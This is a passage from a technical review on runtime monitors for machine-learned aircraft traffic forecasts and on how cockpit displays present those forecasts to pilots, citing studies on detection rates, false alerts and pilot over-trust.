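|---|---|---|
| Whether conditions lie in the operational design domain | Butler's left-hand circuit predicted at another airport | A wrong turn predicted at Butler in normal conditions |
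| Whether the input resembles the training data | A normal circuit predicted for an aircraft gliding low across the field | The old circuit predicted after a change of procedure, while tracks still look normal |
| Whether the output is physically possible | A path that climbs at 6,000 feet per minute | An ordinary turn that the intruder does not make |
| Whether the stated uncertainty is too large | A region that covers half the circuit | A small region in the wrong place |
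| Whether successive outputs agree | A path that flips between left and right every second | The same wrong path every second |

Checks on operating conditions are the easiest to assure, because most of them compare a number with a fixed limit. Knowing which limits to write is harder. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. Its training images all came from 9 a.m. Its success rate dropped after about 2 p.m., because the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway in the picture. The researchers added a rule that the network may run only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. Engineers would probably not have thought of this rule before they saw the failures. A traffic predictor may also depend on conditions that nobody has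 listed, such as the wind on the days its training data were recorded.

Comparing aircraft with the training data can catch some of these unlisted conditions. The developer records how speed, altitude, turn rate and distance from the runway varied in the training tracks, and the monitor rejects any aircraft with a value outside the usual range. However, checking each value separately misses unusual combinations. An altitude of 200 feet is normal beside the runway and a distance of 4 km is normal for an arriving aircraft, but an aircraft at 200 feet and 4 km out is probably in trouble.

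A limit on the model's stated uncertainty works only if that uncertainty grows when the model's errors do. It may not grow at an unfamiliar airport, as discussed in the section on uncertainty.

To check whether successive forecasts agree, the monitor has to compare predictions for the same moment, such as the position at noon as predicted 30 and 29 seconds beforehand. A large change can indicate a fault, but a good predictor also changes its predicted path quickly when the intruder starts to turn, and a strict agreement check would reject the better forecast. The rules by He and Schumann for the taxiing network forbid outputs that jump around and outputs that stay exactly constant for long. A constant output could mean that a camera or program has frozen.

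### Runtime verification with R2U2, Copilot and RTLola

Some of these checks involve time, such as a check on how long a fault has lasted. Engineers can write them precisely in the languages of runtime verification, which checks during operation whether observed behaviour satisfies a stated property. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020) point out in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* that runtime verification detects violations but cannot make a system behave correctly. People still have to decide which properties to check.

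Their example shows why ordinary English is not precise enough. They describe a drone that should stay at least 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically from other aircraft, but then write the requirement with "or" instead of "and". An intruder 300 feet to the side at the same altitude satisfies the "or" version and violates the "and" version. An engineer using FRET, a NASA tool, has to choose between the two. FRET accepts requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into temporal logic. Copilot, NASA's runtime verification framework, then produces C code for the monitor. The code needs a predictable amount of memory and time, which matters on a small flight computer.

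Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. The three used here are:

- □ p, which means that p holds at every moment
- ◇[0,1 s] p, which means that p holds at some moment within the next second
- H[0,2 s] p, which means that p has held throughout the last two seconds

R2U2, a monitor developed partly at NASA, evaluates such formulas during flight, typically once or ten times a second. In He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, one property concerns the angle between the taxiing aircraft and the runway, as the network estimates it. The angle should stay within 10 degrees, but the monitor tolerates larger values for up to two seconds. In slightly simplified form, the property is

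□ ¬H[0,2 s] (|angle| > 10°)

In words, the angle must not stay above 10 degrees for two full seconds. This avoids false alarms from a single bad image but delays the alarm by two seconds. R2U2 is still being developed, and *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) cites both version 3.0 and a 2025 version written in Rust.

A stream language treats each sensor's readings as a sequence of values and defines new sequences from them by formula. RTLola is one such language, and Copilot also uses streams. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) give an example that subtracts the current altitude from the average over the last two minutes and warns if the difference exceeds 50. They say that temporal logics express behaviour over time concisely but usually give only a yes or no, whereas streams can also carry averages and other statistics.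 For a traffic aid, a stream could hold the distance between each forecast position and the aircraft's later position.

Baumeister and colleagues built their monitors for a large unmanned helicopter of the German Aerospace Center. They ran them on a separate programmable chip so that they could not take processor time from the flight software. None of the three monitors needed more than 600 bytes of memory or 2.1 watts. One rule counts the satellite position updates received in the last three seconds and trips if there are fewer than ten. It runs once a second, because a rule that ran only when a message arrived could not detect that messages had stopped.

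### Three properties for the traffic predictor

For each intruder, let m be the last measured position, a the age of that measurement in seconds, and v the intruder's speed. Let p₀ be the start of the displayed path, which represents the intruder's current position, and let zₖ be the forecast altitude k seconds ahead. The limits below are examples for light aircraft.

No path ever requires the intruder to climb or descend faster than 3,000 feet per minute, which is 50 feet per second:

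□ (|zₖ₊₁ − zₖ| ≤ 50 ft for every k from 0 to 59)

Every path starts close to the last measured position, allowing for how far the aircraft has flown since:

□ (|p₀ − m| ≤ 100 m + v × a)

If the last measurement is more than five seconds old, the aid removes the path within one second:

□ (a > 5 s → ◇[0,1 s] path removed)

The continuity property catches mistakes such as attaching one aircraft's path to another aircraft's symbol. At 100 knots and a data age of two seconds, it allows a gap of about 200 m. This allowance grows as the data age, so the property has to be used together with the age limit. The age property depends on what happens over the next second, so the monitor can't report a violation until that second has passed.

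None of the three would reject the wrong forecast of the visitor's turn, but they would catch many programming and data faults.

A monitor's limits need a justification. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues use RTLola to specify a monitor that checks ADS-B positions against an interrogating sensor. The RTCA standard they follow permits a range difference of 0.25 nautical miles (463 m) and requires a new check every ten seconds. The range limit is based on an error budget with six entries of between 69 and 185 m, for the positions of both aircraft, the second sensor, delays and processing. The entries add up to 846 m, but the standard takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 367 m. This is reasonable if the errors are independent, because they will rarely all be large in the same direction. A limit of 846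 m would hardly ever reject sound data, but it would accept much larger errors.

### Checking old forecasts against the track

A monitor can also test a forecast directly by waiting. It stores the region that the aid predicted for a moment 30 seconds ahead and, when that moment comes, checks whether the aircraft is inside. With 95% regions, one check in 20 should be a miss, so a single miss means little. If 20 checks are independent, the probability of four or more misses is

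1 − Σ C(20, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95²⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to 3,

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the 20 checks miss. The result is about 1.6%. If four regions out of 20 miss, the monitor therefore has fairly good evidence that the stated 95% is wrong for the present traffic.

The calculation fails if the checks come from one track, because successive forecasts for the same aircraft tend to miss together, as they do in calibration data. In the extreme case, either all 20 regions contain the aircraft or none do. Four or more misses would then occur 5% of the time, three times the calculated rate, even with perfectly calibrated regions. Twenty successes while an aircraft flies straight are also weak evidence that the forecasts will hold when it turns.

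Using one forecast per flight removes most of this dependence, but collecting 20 flights takes five hours at an airfield with four arrivals an hour, and an aid in a visiting aircraft may never record that many.

The check also comes late for each aircraft. If the aid predicts the visitor's turn 20 seconds before the two aircraft would meet, the monitor cannot score a 30-second forecast until 10 seconds after the encounter. The monitor is more useful against faults that affect all traffic. Suppose the airfield switches to right-hand circuits and the model keeps predicting left turns. Even if every region misses, the monitor needs four flights to reach its limit, so the aid shows wrong paths for at least four aircraft before the monitor trips.

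### Detection rate, false trips and availability

Three measures describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, and the false-trip rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Availability is the share of all outputs that reach the user. A monitor that rejects every output has a detection rate of 100% but an availability of zero.

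With the delayed check, improving one measure makes another worse. Here a false trip is when the monitor trips although coverage is 95%, and a detection is when it trips after coverage has fallen to 80%.

| Misses in 20 needed to trip | False trips | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 79% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 37% |

Increasing the batch from 20 to 100 independent checks, with a limit of 11 misses, lowers the false-trip rate to about 1.1% and raises detection above 99%, but requires five times as many flights. False trips also accumulate, so a rate of 1.6% per batch of 20 gives an 80% chance of at least one in 100 batches.

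### Three monitor families on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared the three families on vision-based landing, in which a neural network draws a box around the runway in a camera image. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway.

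The first monitor, which covered operating conditions, checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range for a normal approach. The second compared each image with the training data on four properties: brightness, saturation, disorder and the amount of visible edges. The third compared values near the end of the network with those that accompanied correct detections in training. The table converts the results into the measures above and adds the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

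| Monitor | Detection rate | False trips | Availability | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 80% | 19.6% |
| Resemblance to training data | 20% | 19% | 81% | 19.9% |
| The network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 89% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 59% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other. Together they cut the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%, almost as much as the sum of their separate reductions. However, much of this improvement came from rejecting more images. A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal detection and false-trip rates, and the monitors of conditions and training data did only slightly better. When all three monitors accepted an image, the network was still wrong 17.7% of the time. Dario and colleagues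 conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

These figures slightly understate the usefulness of the operating-conditions monitor. It is meant to keep the network within the conditions it was designed for, and a regulator may want it to reject an image outside them even if the network is right.

The comparison with training data was far more useful on deliberately degraded images. With heavy random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor of internal values detected only 6% of these errors, while the comparison with training data detected all of them, because it rejected every image. But it also rejected 99.8% of images with light noise, although the network was still right on 68% of those. It detected only about 16% of the errors caused by a medium frosted blur.

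The general lesson that checks examining different things catch different faults probably carries over to traffic prediction, but the percentages do not. A runway is visible in the image, so a good enough network could find it every time, and an error often leaves traces in the network's internal values. A track that ends before a turn may contain no sign of the turn. The monitor of internal values would then have nothing to detect, so its detection rate for wrong forecasts could be lower than the 20% it achieved here.

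### RAIM, and a neural network that has to fit a runway

The satellite navigation check from the previous section is called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs distances to four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. If it measures a fifth distance and one of the five is badly wrong, usually no position fits them all, and the remaining mismatches, called residuals, reveal the fault.

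Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted the test to a neural network that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image. For each corner the network gives a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, each with a standard deviation σ. The monitor has a record of the runway's true dimensions. It searches for the camera position and angle that best explain the eight coordinates, calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares these points with the network's output:

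S = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the residual for coordinate i. Six numbers describe the camera's position and angle, so the eight coordinates leave two degrees of freedom for the test. If the errors are normally distributed with the stated standard deviations, S exceeds a threshold s with probability e^(−s/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives false alarms on 1% of fault-free images.

Valentin and colleagues trained their network on about 10,000 images from the collection Dario and colleagues used, and validated it on another 1,261. They then simulated a serious fault by misplacing the far end of the runway by 184 m. The values of S for the faulty cases were clearly separate from those for normal images. This is good evidence that the test detects one large error of a particular shape, but they do not report how small an error it can detect.

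The result also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates, which were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, S would be 1.44 times too large on average, and the false-trip rate at the threshold of 9.2 would be about 4% instead of 1%. Standard deviations that are too large make S too small, so the test misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues explain this, but then recommend slightly overstating the uncertainty to keep the test more sensitive, even though by their own explanation this makes it less sensitive.

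Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect a fault if the errors are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network shifts all four corners in the same direction, a slightly different camera angle may fit the shifted corners almost perfectly, and S stays small.

In a traffic aid, the residual test could check the predictor's input, but no residual can show whether the intruder will turn. Eleven horizontal positions contain 22 coordinates. Five numbers describe a steady turn (two for the starting point and one each for speed, heading and turn rate), which leaves 17 coordinates for the test. The test would detect a single position far out of line from its large residual, but it would miss a satellite navigation fault that shifted all eleven positions equally, because such a shift doesn't change the residuals.

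### A guaranteed miss rate in simulated flight tests

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts danger and limits how often it fails to warn. In the simulation, a test pilot applies rudder one way and then the other, for a second each, in an aircraft whose exact response is uncertain. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor has to warn the pilot at least a quarter of a second before that happens.

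The monitor uses the last three measurements, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It compares this prediction with examples from earlier simulated runs and scores whether it is closer to an unsafe example or a safe one. Feldman and colleagues set the alert threshold by conformal prediction, using only unsafe runs for calibration, so the guarantee applies to missed alerts. If the user accepts a miss rate of 10%, the monitor fails to warn in time in at most 10% of unsafe runs, on average.

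Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times, each time from 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 runs. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. With 50 unsafe runs, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2%. It also gives no guarantee about false trips, which they measured separately.

A simpler monitor, which predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it with the known limit, gave fewer false trips at the same permitted miss rates. It needed no stored examples. Feldman and colleagues developed their method for cases where nobody can write down such a limit. The result suggests that when engineers have a clear rule, they should apply it to the predicted value rather than train a classifier to replace it.

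A guaranteed limit on missed alerts would be valuable in a traffic aid, because missed conflicts are the hardest errors to find. But calibration needs examples of real conflicts. If one encounter in 1,000 is a conflict, collecting 50 conflicts takes about 50,000 encounters. Simulated conflicts are easier to obtain, but the guarantee then holds only for real traffic that behaves like the simulation. A 30-second warning also requires predicting what the other pilot will decide to do, whereas an aircraft's motion over a quarter of a second depends mostly on physics and on controls the pilot has already moved.

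### World2Rules: learning readable rules for airports

People who write rules for a monitor may leave some out. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University that learns rules from 300 incident and accident reports and from recordings of routine traffic on the ground. A language model extracts facts from each report, such as which aircraft was landing on which runway, and a second model extracts facts from images of routine traffic. A logic program then searches for rules that cover the dangerous cases and none of the routine ones. If the facts from a report contradict the rest, the system removes some of them or discards the report.

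The result is a set of 15 rules that a person can read. One of them, in simplified notation, is

collision(A, B) ← landing(B, R) ∧ crossing(A, R)

One rule identifies a collision risk between aircraft A and B if B is landing on runway R while A is crossing it. An engineer can check this rule, correct it or trace it to a requirement, unlike the parameters of a neural network.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 runway scenarios, 28 real and 10 constructed, which contained 44 dangerous cases and 44 safe ones. The rules detected 39 of the 44 dangerous cases (88.6%) and produced no false trips. When trained on only ten reports, they detected 36%. A language model that wrote rules directly from the reports did much worse, with an F1 score of 70.4% compared with 94.0%. F1 combines the share of dangerous cases a system finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. Gadget's *AI tool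 takes on airport chaos* reports the gap as "23.6% more accurate", but the difference is 23.6 percentage points in F1.

Zero false alarms in 44 safe cases is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6.6%, at 95% confidence. At a busy airport, where nearly all movements are safe, even a 1% rate would produce many false alarms. In the test, people entered the facts for each scenario by hand. In live use, software would have to identify which aircraft was crossing which runway, and its errors would add to those of the rules.

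According to Gadget, World2Rules is meant to check and explain the forecasts of Amelia-TF, a learned predictor of movements on the airport surface, but the published test did not include that step. Such checks are also harder in the air. Runways and taxiways have definite edges, so "crossing" and "holding" have clear meanings, but a circuit has no marked boundaries. The current rules also do not account for how positions change over time, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. Two aircraft half a mile apart on the downwind leg may be safely in sequence or seconds from a collision, depending on their speeds and headings.

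A readable rule can identify a predicted conflict and show the pilot why it is dangerous. But like other checks on a forecast, it cannot detect a conflict that the predictor has left out.

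## Showing the forecast to the pilot

If a wrong forecast passes every monitor, only the pilot can still catch it, and whether the pilot does depends partly on how the aid draws it. Since about 1980, researchers have used simulators to test how pilots perform with traffic displays that show predicted paths. Most of the predictions in these tests were correct, so the results are better evidence of the benefit of a good forecast than of the harm from a bad one.

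### Judging future position from a screen

Pilots could not accurately judge another aircraft's future position from a traffic display unless it had predictor symbols, in a series of experiments summarised in *Potential Interactions of Collision Avoidance Advisories and Cockpit Displays of Traffic Information* (Palmer and Ellis, 1983). When they had to avoid traffic using only the display, they began to manoeuvre well before a collision avoidance system would have issued an advisory.

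The time until an aircraft arrives depends on both its distance and its speed, but people tend to judge it by distance. *Cockpit Displays of Traffic Information and Pilot Bias in Time-to-Contact Judgments* found that extra display features reduced the effect of this bias. With a data tag on the display, pilots answered in 4.13 seconds, compared with 4.50 without it, and rated their confidence at 79 out of 100, compared with 72.

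In *Separation Monitoring with Four Types of Predictors on a Cockpit Display*, Jago and Palmer (1982) asked airline pilots to judge where an intruder would be relative to their own aircraft. The pilots made fewer errors when the predictor included the rate of turn. It made little difference whether a curved predictor showed movement over the ground or relative to the pilot's own aircraft.

### What pilots did with true intentions

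*Experimental Studies of the Effect of Intent Information on Cockpit Traffic Displays* (Barhydt and Hansman, 1997) compared four displays that showed different amounts of information about an intruder's plans. The last column gives each display's share of the pilots' overall preference.

| Display | Information about the intruder | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Position, relative altitude, whether it is climbing or descending | 5% |
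| Rate | The same, plus heading | 23% |
| Commanded State | The same as Rate, plus the heading and altitude set in the autopilot | 46% |
| FMS-Path | The same as TCAS, plus the route programmed in the flight computer | 26% |

Every display except the TCAS display also showed a conflict band, a yellow or red stretch of the ownship's path where the two aircraft would come too close.

Eight airline pilots, with an average of about 10,900 flight hours, flew five scenarios with each display. They had to stay at least 2 nautical miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically from other traffic. They broke these limits somewhat less often when the display showed more intent information, but the differences were not statistically significant. The display had a clearer effect on when pilots took avoiding action, which was earliest with the programmed route and latest with the TCAS display. Pilots who waited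 until the last 20 seconds broke the limits more than 80% of the time, while those who acted at least two minutes ahead never did.

In a scenario with two intruders, pilots broke the limits significantly less often with the programmed-route display than with the Rate or Commanded State display. Its conflict band appeared 104 seconds earlier because it took the programmed route into account, and the pilots acted 78 seconds earlier. When the bands appeared at the same time on all three displays, the programmed route made little difference. The pilots did not prefer the programmed-route display, and more than half found it too cluttered.

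Eight more airline pilots, two of them recently retired, then flew with conflict bands, autopilot settings or both. Each led to significantly fewer violations than the TCAS display alone, and combining them helped little more. When a band appeared two minutes ahead, pilots took 42 seconds to act on it with the TCAS display, but only 14 seconds if they could also see the intruder's autopilot settings. Longer warnings did not reduce violations, and pilots waited more than a minute before acting on them.

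In one scenario from the first experiment, an intruder descended towards the ownship and levelled off 1,000 feet above it. The Commanded State and FMS-Path displays showed that it would level off, but Barhydt and Hansman kept the conflict band on the screen until it began to do so. They did not want to remove a warning just because the intruder intended to level off. The pilots manoeuvred in 9 of 10 such encounters. They may have overlooked the planned altitude, distrusted it or simply obeyed the band. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that most pilots will act on a straight-line warning even if the forecast beside it shows the intruder turning away. That is the safer mistake, but showing the turn may not prevent many unnecessary manoeuvres.

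In one scenario of the second experiment, the intruder changed course or altitude after the ownship had begun to avoid it. Conflict bands significantly reduced violations in this scenario, but autopilot settings did not appear to help. Barhydt and Hansman suggest that pilots could interpret a change in the band more quickly.

All the intentions on these displays were real, because they came from the simulated intruder's autopilot or route. A pilot flying a circuit by hand has no such settings to transmit, so a learned predictor has to predict the intentions that Barhydt and Hansman could take directly from the simulation.

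### Workload, and predictors that are sometimes wrong

*Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display* (Wickens and Morphew, 1997) tested whether predicted paths add to a pilot's workload. The abstract reports 18 pilots, but the method section lists 15 flight instructors, and the statistics fit 15.

The simplest of the three displays drew a 45-second path for the ownship only. The second added a path for the intruder. The third also had a threat vector, a line from the ownship's path towards the place where the intruder would pass closest. The line was as long as the required separation, so if its tip touched the intruder's path, the aircraft were going to come too close.

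Pilots had fewer predicted conflicts with each addition to the display. After allowing for differences between pilots, the choice of display accounted for about 58% of the remaining variation in predicted conflicts, a large effect. The corresponding figure for actual conflicts was 18%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Mental demand fell significantly, with the display accounting for 40% of the remaining variation (p < 0.01). Overall workload also fell, but the effect was not significant (18%, p = 0.08).

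The pilots also had to watch for faint marks at the top of the screen, as a stand-in for looking outside. They took about 4.1 seconds to notice a mark and missed 30% of them. These results did not differ significantly between displays, so the easier displays did not measurably improve how well the pilots looked out.

The threat vector seems to have made pilots turn more. Display format also affected manoeuvres in an experiment listed with *Human Interface Criteria for Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*. With a flat map and a side view, pilots preferred to turn away from an approaching intruder, even when this went against their training to turn right. Two aircraft that meet head-on pass clear if both pilots turn right, but may stay on a collision course if one turns left.

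Wickens and Morphew's intruder never changed its speed or heading in response to the ownship, and the pilots were told this. The predicted path was therefore reliable throughout. *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (Wickens, Gempler and Morphew, 2000) included an experiment in which predictions were occasionally wrong. The errors reduced performance somewhat, particularly when the wrong prediction showed a complicated conflict. But the pilots knew how unreliable the predictor was and divided their attention fairly well between it and the aircraft's actual state. At an unfamiliar airfield, neither the pilot nor the developer may know the error rate.

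### Recent work

No published experiment appears to have measured what pilots do with a machine-learned forecast of another aircraft's path. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from the European Union's research information service CORDIS, describes a simulator study in which 21 commercial pilots tested an AI cockpit assistant in September and October 2025. Collins Aerospace developed the assistant with Boeing. The researchers asked how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it, and how the assistant affects their workload and situational awareness.

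*Fly Away* (2025) summarises a virtual-reality study of automated air taxis in which a path made of chevrons increased users' trust and sense of safety more than other designs did, and was particularly helpful when there was other traffic. But trust is a poor measure of a forecasting aid, because a clearly drawn path could raise trust just as much when the forecast is wrong.

### Seven ways to draw an uncertain path

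There is little direct evidence about how pilots read different displays of an uncertain traffic forecast. The misreadings in this table are inferences from what each form shows and leaves out, and a developer would have to test whether pilots make them.

| Form | Likely misreading | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | The aircraft will fly exactly this path | Use it only for the straight-line forecast |
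| Widening cone | The edge is a wall, and the middle is the most likely path | Use a broken edge, and only where the possible paths fill the cone |
| Several branches | The bright branch is certain and the faint one impossible | Draw every branch equally bright |
| Shaded probability region | The aircraft will be at the darkest point, and unshaded airspace is safe | Use flat shading and state the coverage |
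| Conflict zone | Everywhere outside the zone is safe | Update it constantly and keep the intruder in view |
| Number | "70%" is the chance of a collision, or is exact | Name the event: "7 in 10 turn here" |
| Verbal grade | "Unlikely" means that the pilot can ignore it | Use words that call for an action, such as "look left" |

A cone, like an ellipse, represents sensor error better than it represents uncertainty about whether the intruder will turn or fly straight. After 30 seconds of a standard turn, the intruder is 45 degrees to one side of its original heading, as seen from where the turn began. A cone that allows for a turn either way therefore has to open 45 degrees on each side. Much of the cone covers airspace that the intruder would not enter whether it turned or flew straight.

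Branches show the choice better, but a pilot can easily dismiss a faint branch, even though over many flights some intruders will follow it. Region edges mislead in a similar way. If the screen shows three intruders, each with a 95% region, and their errors are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one will be outside its region.

Petit and colleagues draw FlowATC's forecasts as a fan of 20 coloured paths and as a heat map of final positions. The heat map is long and narrow for an aircraft flying straight and spreads sideways before an approach turn. They suggest using the heat map as an input to conflict calculations. These could use small probabilities that a pilot would hardly notice on a screen, where they appear as a pale patch.

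*Detecting and avoiding conflicts between aircraft* (Gariel, Piette and colleagues, 2021) describes a patented design in which the pilot sees a conflict zone as if looking out from the cockpit. Another symbol shows where the ownship is heading and moves with the controls, so the pilot can steer the symbol out of the zone. The zone is calculated from the predicted paths of both aircraft, so if the intruder's predicted path is wrong, the pilot may steer into the real conflict. Barhydt and Hansman's conflict bands, which used current motion, had a related weakness, because after a band disappeared the ownship was clear only if neither aircraft manoeuvred again.

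### Over-trust and false alerts

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe distinguish two ways of depending on an alert. Compliance means responding when it sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alerts tend to reduce compliance, and missed conflicts tend to reduce reliance.

Two experiments each tested 12 student pilots. The pilots had to keep a cursor inside a box, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within 3 miles. An automatic alert helped them but was wrong about a quarter of the time. In the second experiment, it missed fewer conflicts but gave more false alerts. The table gives the counts for the ordinary two-level alert and the pilots' average results over all conditions.

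| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the alert missed | 10 of 46 | 4 of 46 |
| False alerts for harmless aircraft | 10 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 78% | 72% |
| Pilots' ability to identify conflicts (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Error on the cursor task | 274 | 245 |

A d′ of zero means guessing. If both kinds of error are equally common, 1.89 corresponds to about 83% correct and 3.38 to about 95%. Pilots therefore did better on both tasks with the alert that gave more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe think the pilots trusted this alert more when it was silent and gave less attention to checking the traffic display. They could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy. Responses were about a second slower in some conditions, which suggests that false alerts weakened compliance slightly.

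However, pilots had nearly as much reason to believe the alerts in the second experiment as in the first. In the earlier example with rare conflicts, only 9% of alerts were correct. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution in extending their results to cases where conflicts are that rare.

In a dissertation with similar tasks, Colcombe found the opposite effect on the pilots' other work. More false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate memory. Both results are plausible, because pilots who trust the system to alert them check the traffic less often, but every extra alert interrupts them. Which effect is larger probably depends on the number of alerts and the difficulty of the other task.

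The evidence on over-trust is also mixed. *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System for the Cockpit Display* (Xu, Wickens and Rantanen, 2005) compared pilots who had an imperfect alert with similar pilots who had none. About half the pilots with the alert depended on it. The alert helped them only on difficult problems and only when it was right, but its errors did them no measurable harm. Errors did cause harm in the 2000 experiment with predicted paths. The difference may be because Xu's pilots watched encounters and judged how they would end, while the pilots in the 2000 experiment had to fly the aircraft.

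An aid in service might be right for months before its first serious error, so each pilot's first encounter with a failure is the most realistic test of over-trust. This test gives only one result per pilot, so a small trial leaves a wide margin of error. If all 24 pilots in a trial noticed the failure, the share of pilots in general who would miss it could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence.

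Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from showing pilots the aid's confidence. They compared a two-level alert with a three-level one that added a warning for borderline cases. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with the three-level alert, and pilots were no better at identifying conflicts. In the second, the visual version of the three-level alert slowed their responses when tracking was difficult. Pilots may benefit more from knowing a predictor's overall reliability beforehand than from interpreting a new confidence level during each encounter.

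Reasons also take time to read. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a screen that shows controllers an AI system's planned paths and conflict alerts, but shows the system's reasoning only on request. That seems sensible for a cockpit too. A reason can make a wrong forecast more convincing. For example, "most aircraft turn here" would correctly explain why the system forecast a turn for the visitor in the circuit, even though the visitor would fly straight on.

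### Keeping measurements and forecasts apart

Pilots need to distinguish a measured position, a straight-line forecast and a learned forecast at a glance. Different shapes and line styles are safer than colour alone, because sunlight can wash out a screen and some pilots have weak colour vision. An ordinary forecast should not be yellow or red, because TCAS displays use a yellow circle for a traffic advisory and a red square for a resolution advisory.

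If the aid always draws the straight-line forecast as a solid line and adds the learned forecast in another style, the solid line still means the same thing after the aid rejects the learned forecast, removes it and adds a label.

When the last measured position is old, the straight line would also start in the wrong place. The aid can instead remove both forecasts, leave a hollow symbol at that position and draw a circle that grows as the data ages. For an aircraft flying at 100 knots, the radius reaches 1 km after 20 seconds.

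A blank screen is harder to design, because it can mean that nobody nearby is transmitting, that terrain is blocking the signals or that the receiver has failed. "No traffic" would be wrong in all three cases, since there may be aircraft without ADS-B. "No aircraft received" is accurate, and showing the time of the last reception helps the pilot judge whether the lack of signals is normal. A self-test can detect many electronic faults but may miss a blocked antenna, so the message should not change to an all-clear after a successful test.

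### The circuit display, redrawn

The following design for the light aircraft in the circuit uses a map 10 cm high that covers 4 nautical miles, so one millimetre represents 74 m. The receiver status and the number of aircraft received stay at the edge of the screen. The sizes and time limits are starting points for a simulator test.

| Situation | Symbols | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | Solid white arrowhead with relative altitude | None |
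| Straight-line forecast | Solid white line to the position 30 seconds ahead | None |
| Learned forecast | Two dashed circles, equally bright, one for a turn and one for straight flight | MAY TURN |
| Straight-line check finds a conflict | Filled yellow circle in place of the arrowhead; the line stays, the dashed circles disappear | TRAFFIC, with spoken direction, distance and relative altitude |
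| Learned forecast fails a check | Arrowhead and line stay; dashed circles disappear | NO FORECAST |
| Position more than 5 seconds old | Hollow arrowhead inside a growing circle; no forecasts | OLD POSITION, with its age |
| Airport outside the operational design domain | Arrowheads and lines only | FORECASTS OFF: AIRPORT NOT COVERED |
| Nothing received | Map with the message across the middle | NO AIRCRAFT RECEIVED – LOOK OUT |
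| Receiver failed | Map crossed out | TRAFFIC RECEIVER FAILED |

To limit clutter, the aid adds dashed circles only for aircraft that could come close to the ownship within the next minute. Each circle has a radius of 300 m, or 4 mm on the screen, and should contain at least 95% of the aircraft that make the predicted manoeuvre. The display shows no probability for the turn, because the predictor's scores may not be reliable probabilities and the pilot should look out for the intruder whether or not it turns.

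Thirty seconds before the two aircraft would meet, they are 3.1 km apart, or 42 mm on the screen. The dashed circle for straight flight surrounds the end of the ownship's line, and the circle for the turn is 15 mm away. The pilot can see that the encounter depends on whether the intruder turns, and can ask its pilot by radio.

If the intruder begins a standard turn at that moment, its heading will have changed by 30 degrees ten seconds later. The straight-line check then predicts that the two aircraft will pass about 660 m apart. This is beyond the alert limit of 500 m, so the aid gives no alert. A local pilot who turns a few seconds later may still cause an unnecessary alert.

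The visitor is still flying straight after those ten seconds, so the check predicts a collision in 20 seconds. The aid says "Traffic, twelve o'clock, one mile, same altitude", and both dashed circles disappear so that the possible turn does not distract the pilot from the warning. The aid speaks because Wickens and Colcombe's pilots identified conflicts better with spoken alerts than with visual ones in the first experiment (d′ of 2.14 against 1.37). The advantage was much smaller in the second experiment, where speech also seemed to disturb tracking slightly, so the aid does not speak for ordinary forecasts. The dashed circles return only after five seconds without a predicted conflict, to prevent flicker.

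Removing both circles during the alert may not be the best choice. In Barhydt and Hansman's study, pilots acted sooner on a warning when the intruder's settings were also on the screen, so keeping the circle for straight flight might help the pilot respond to the visitor. A simulator trial could compare this design with one that removes only the circle for the turn, and measure how soon pilots look outside and what manoeuvre they choose.

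## Whether an advisory role justifies lighter proof

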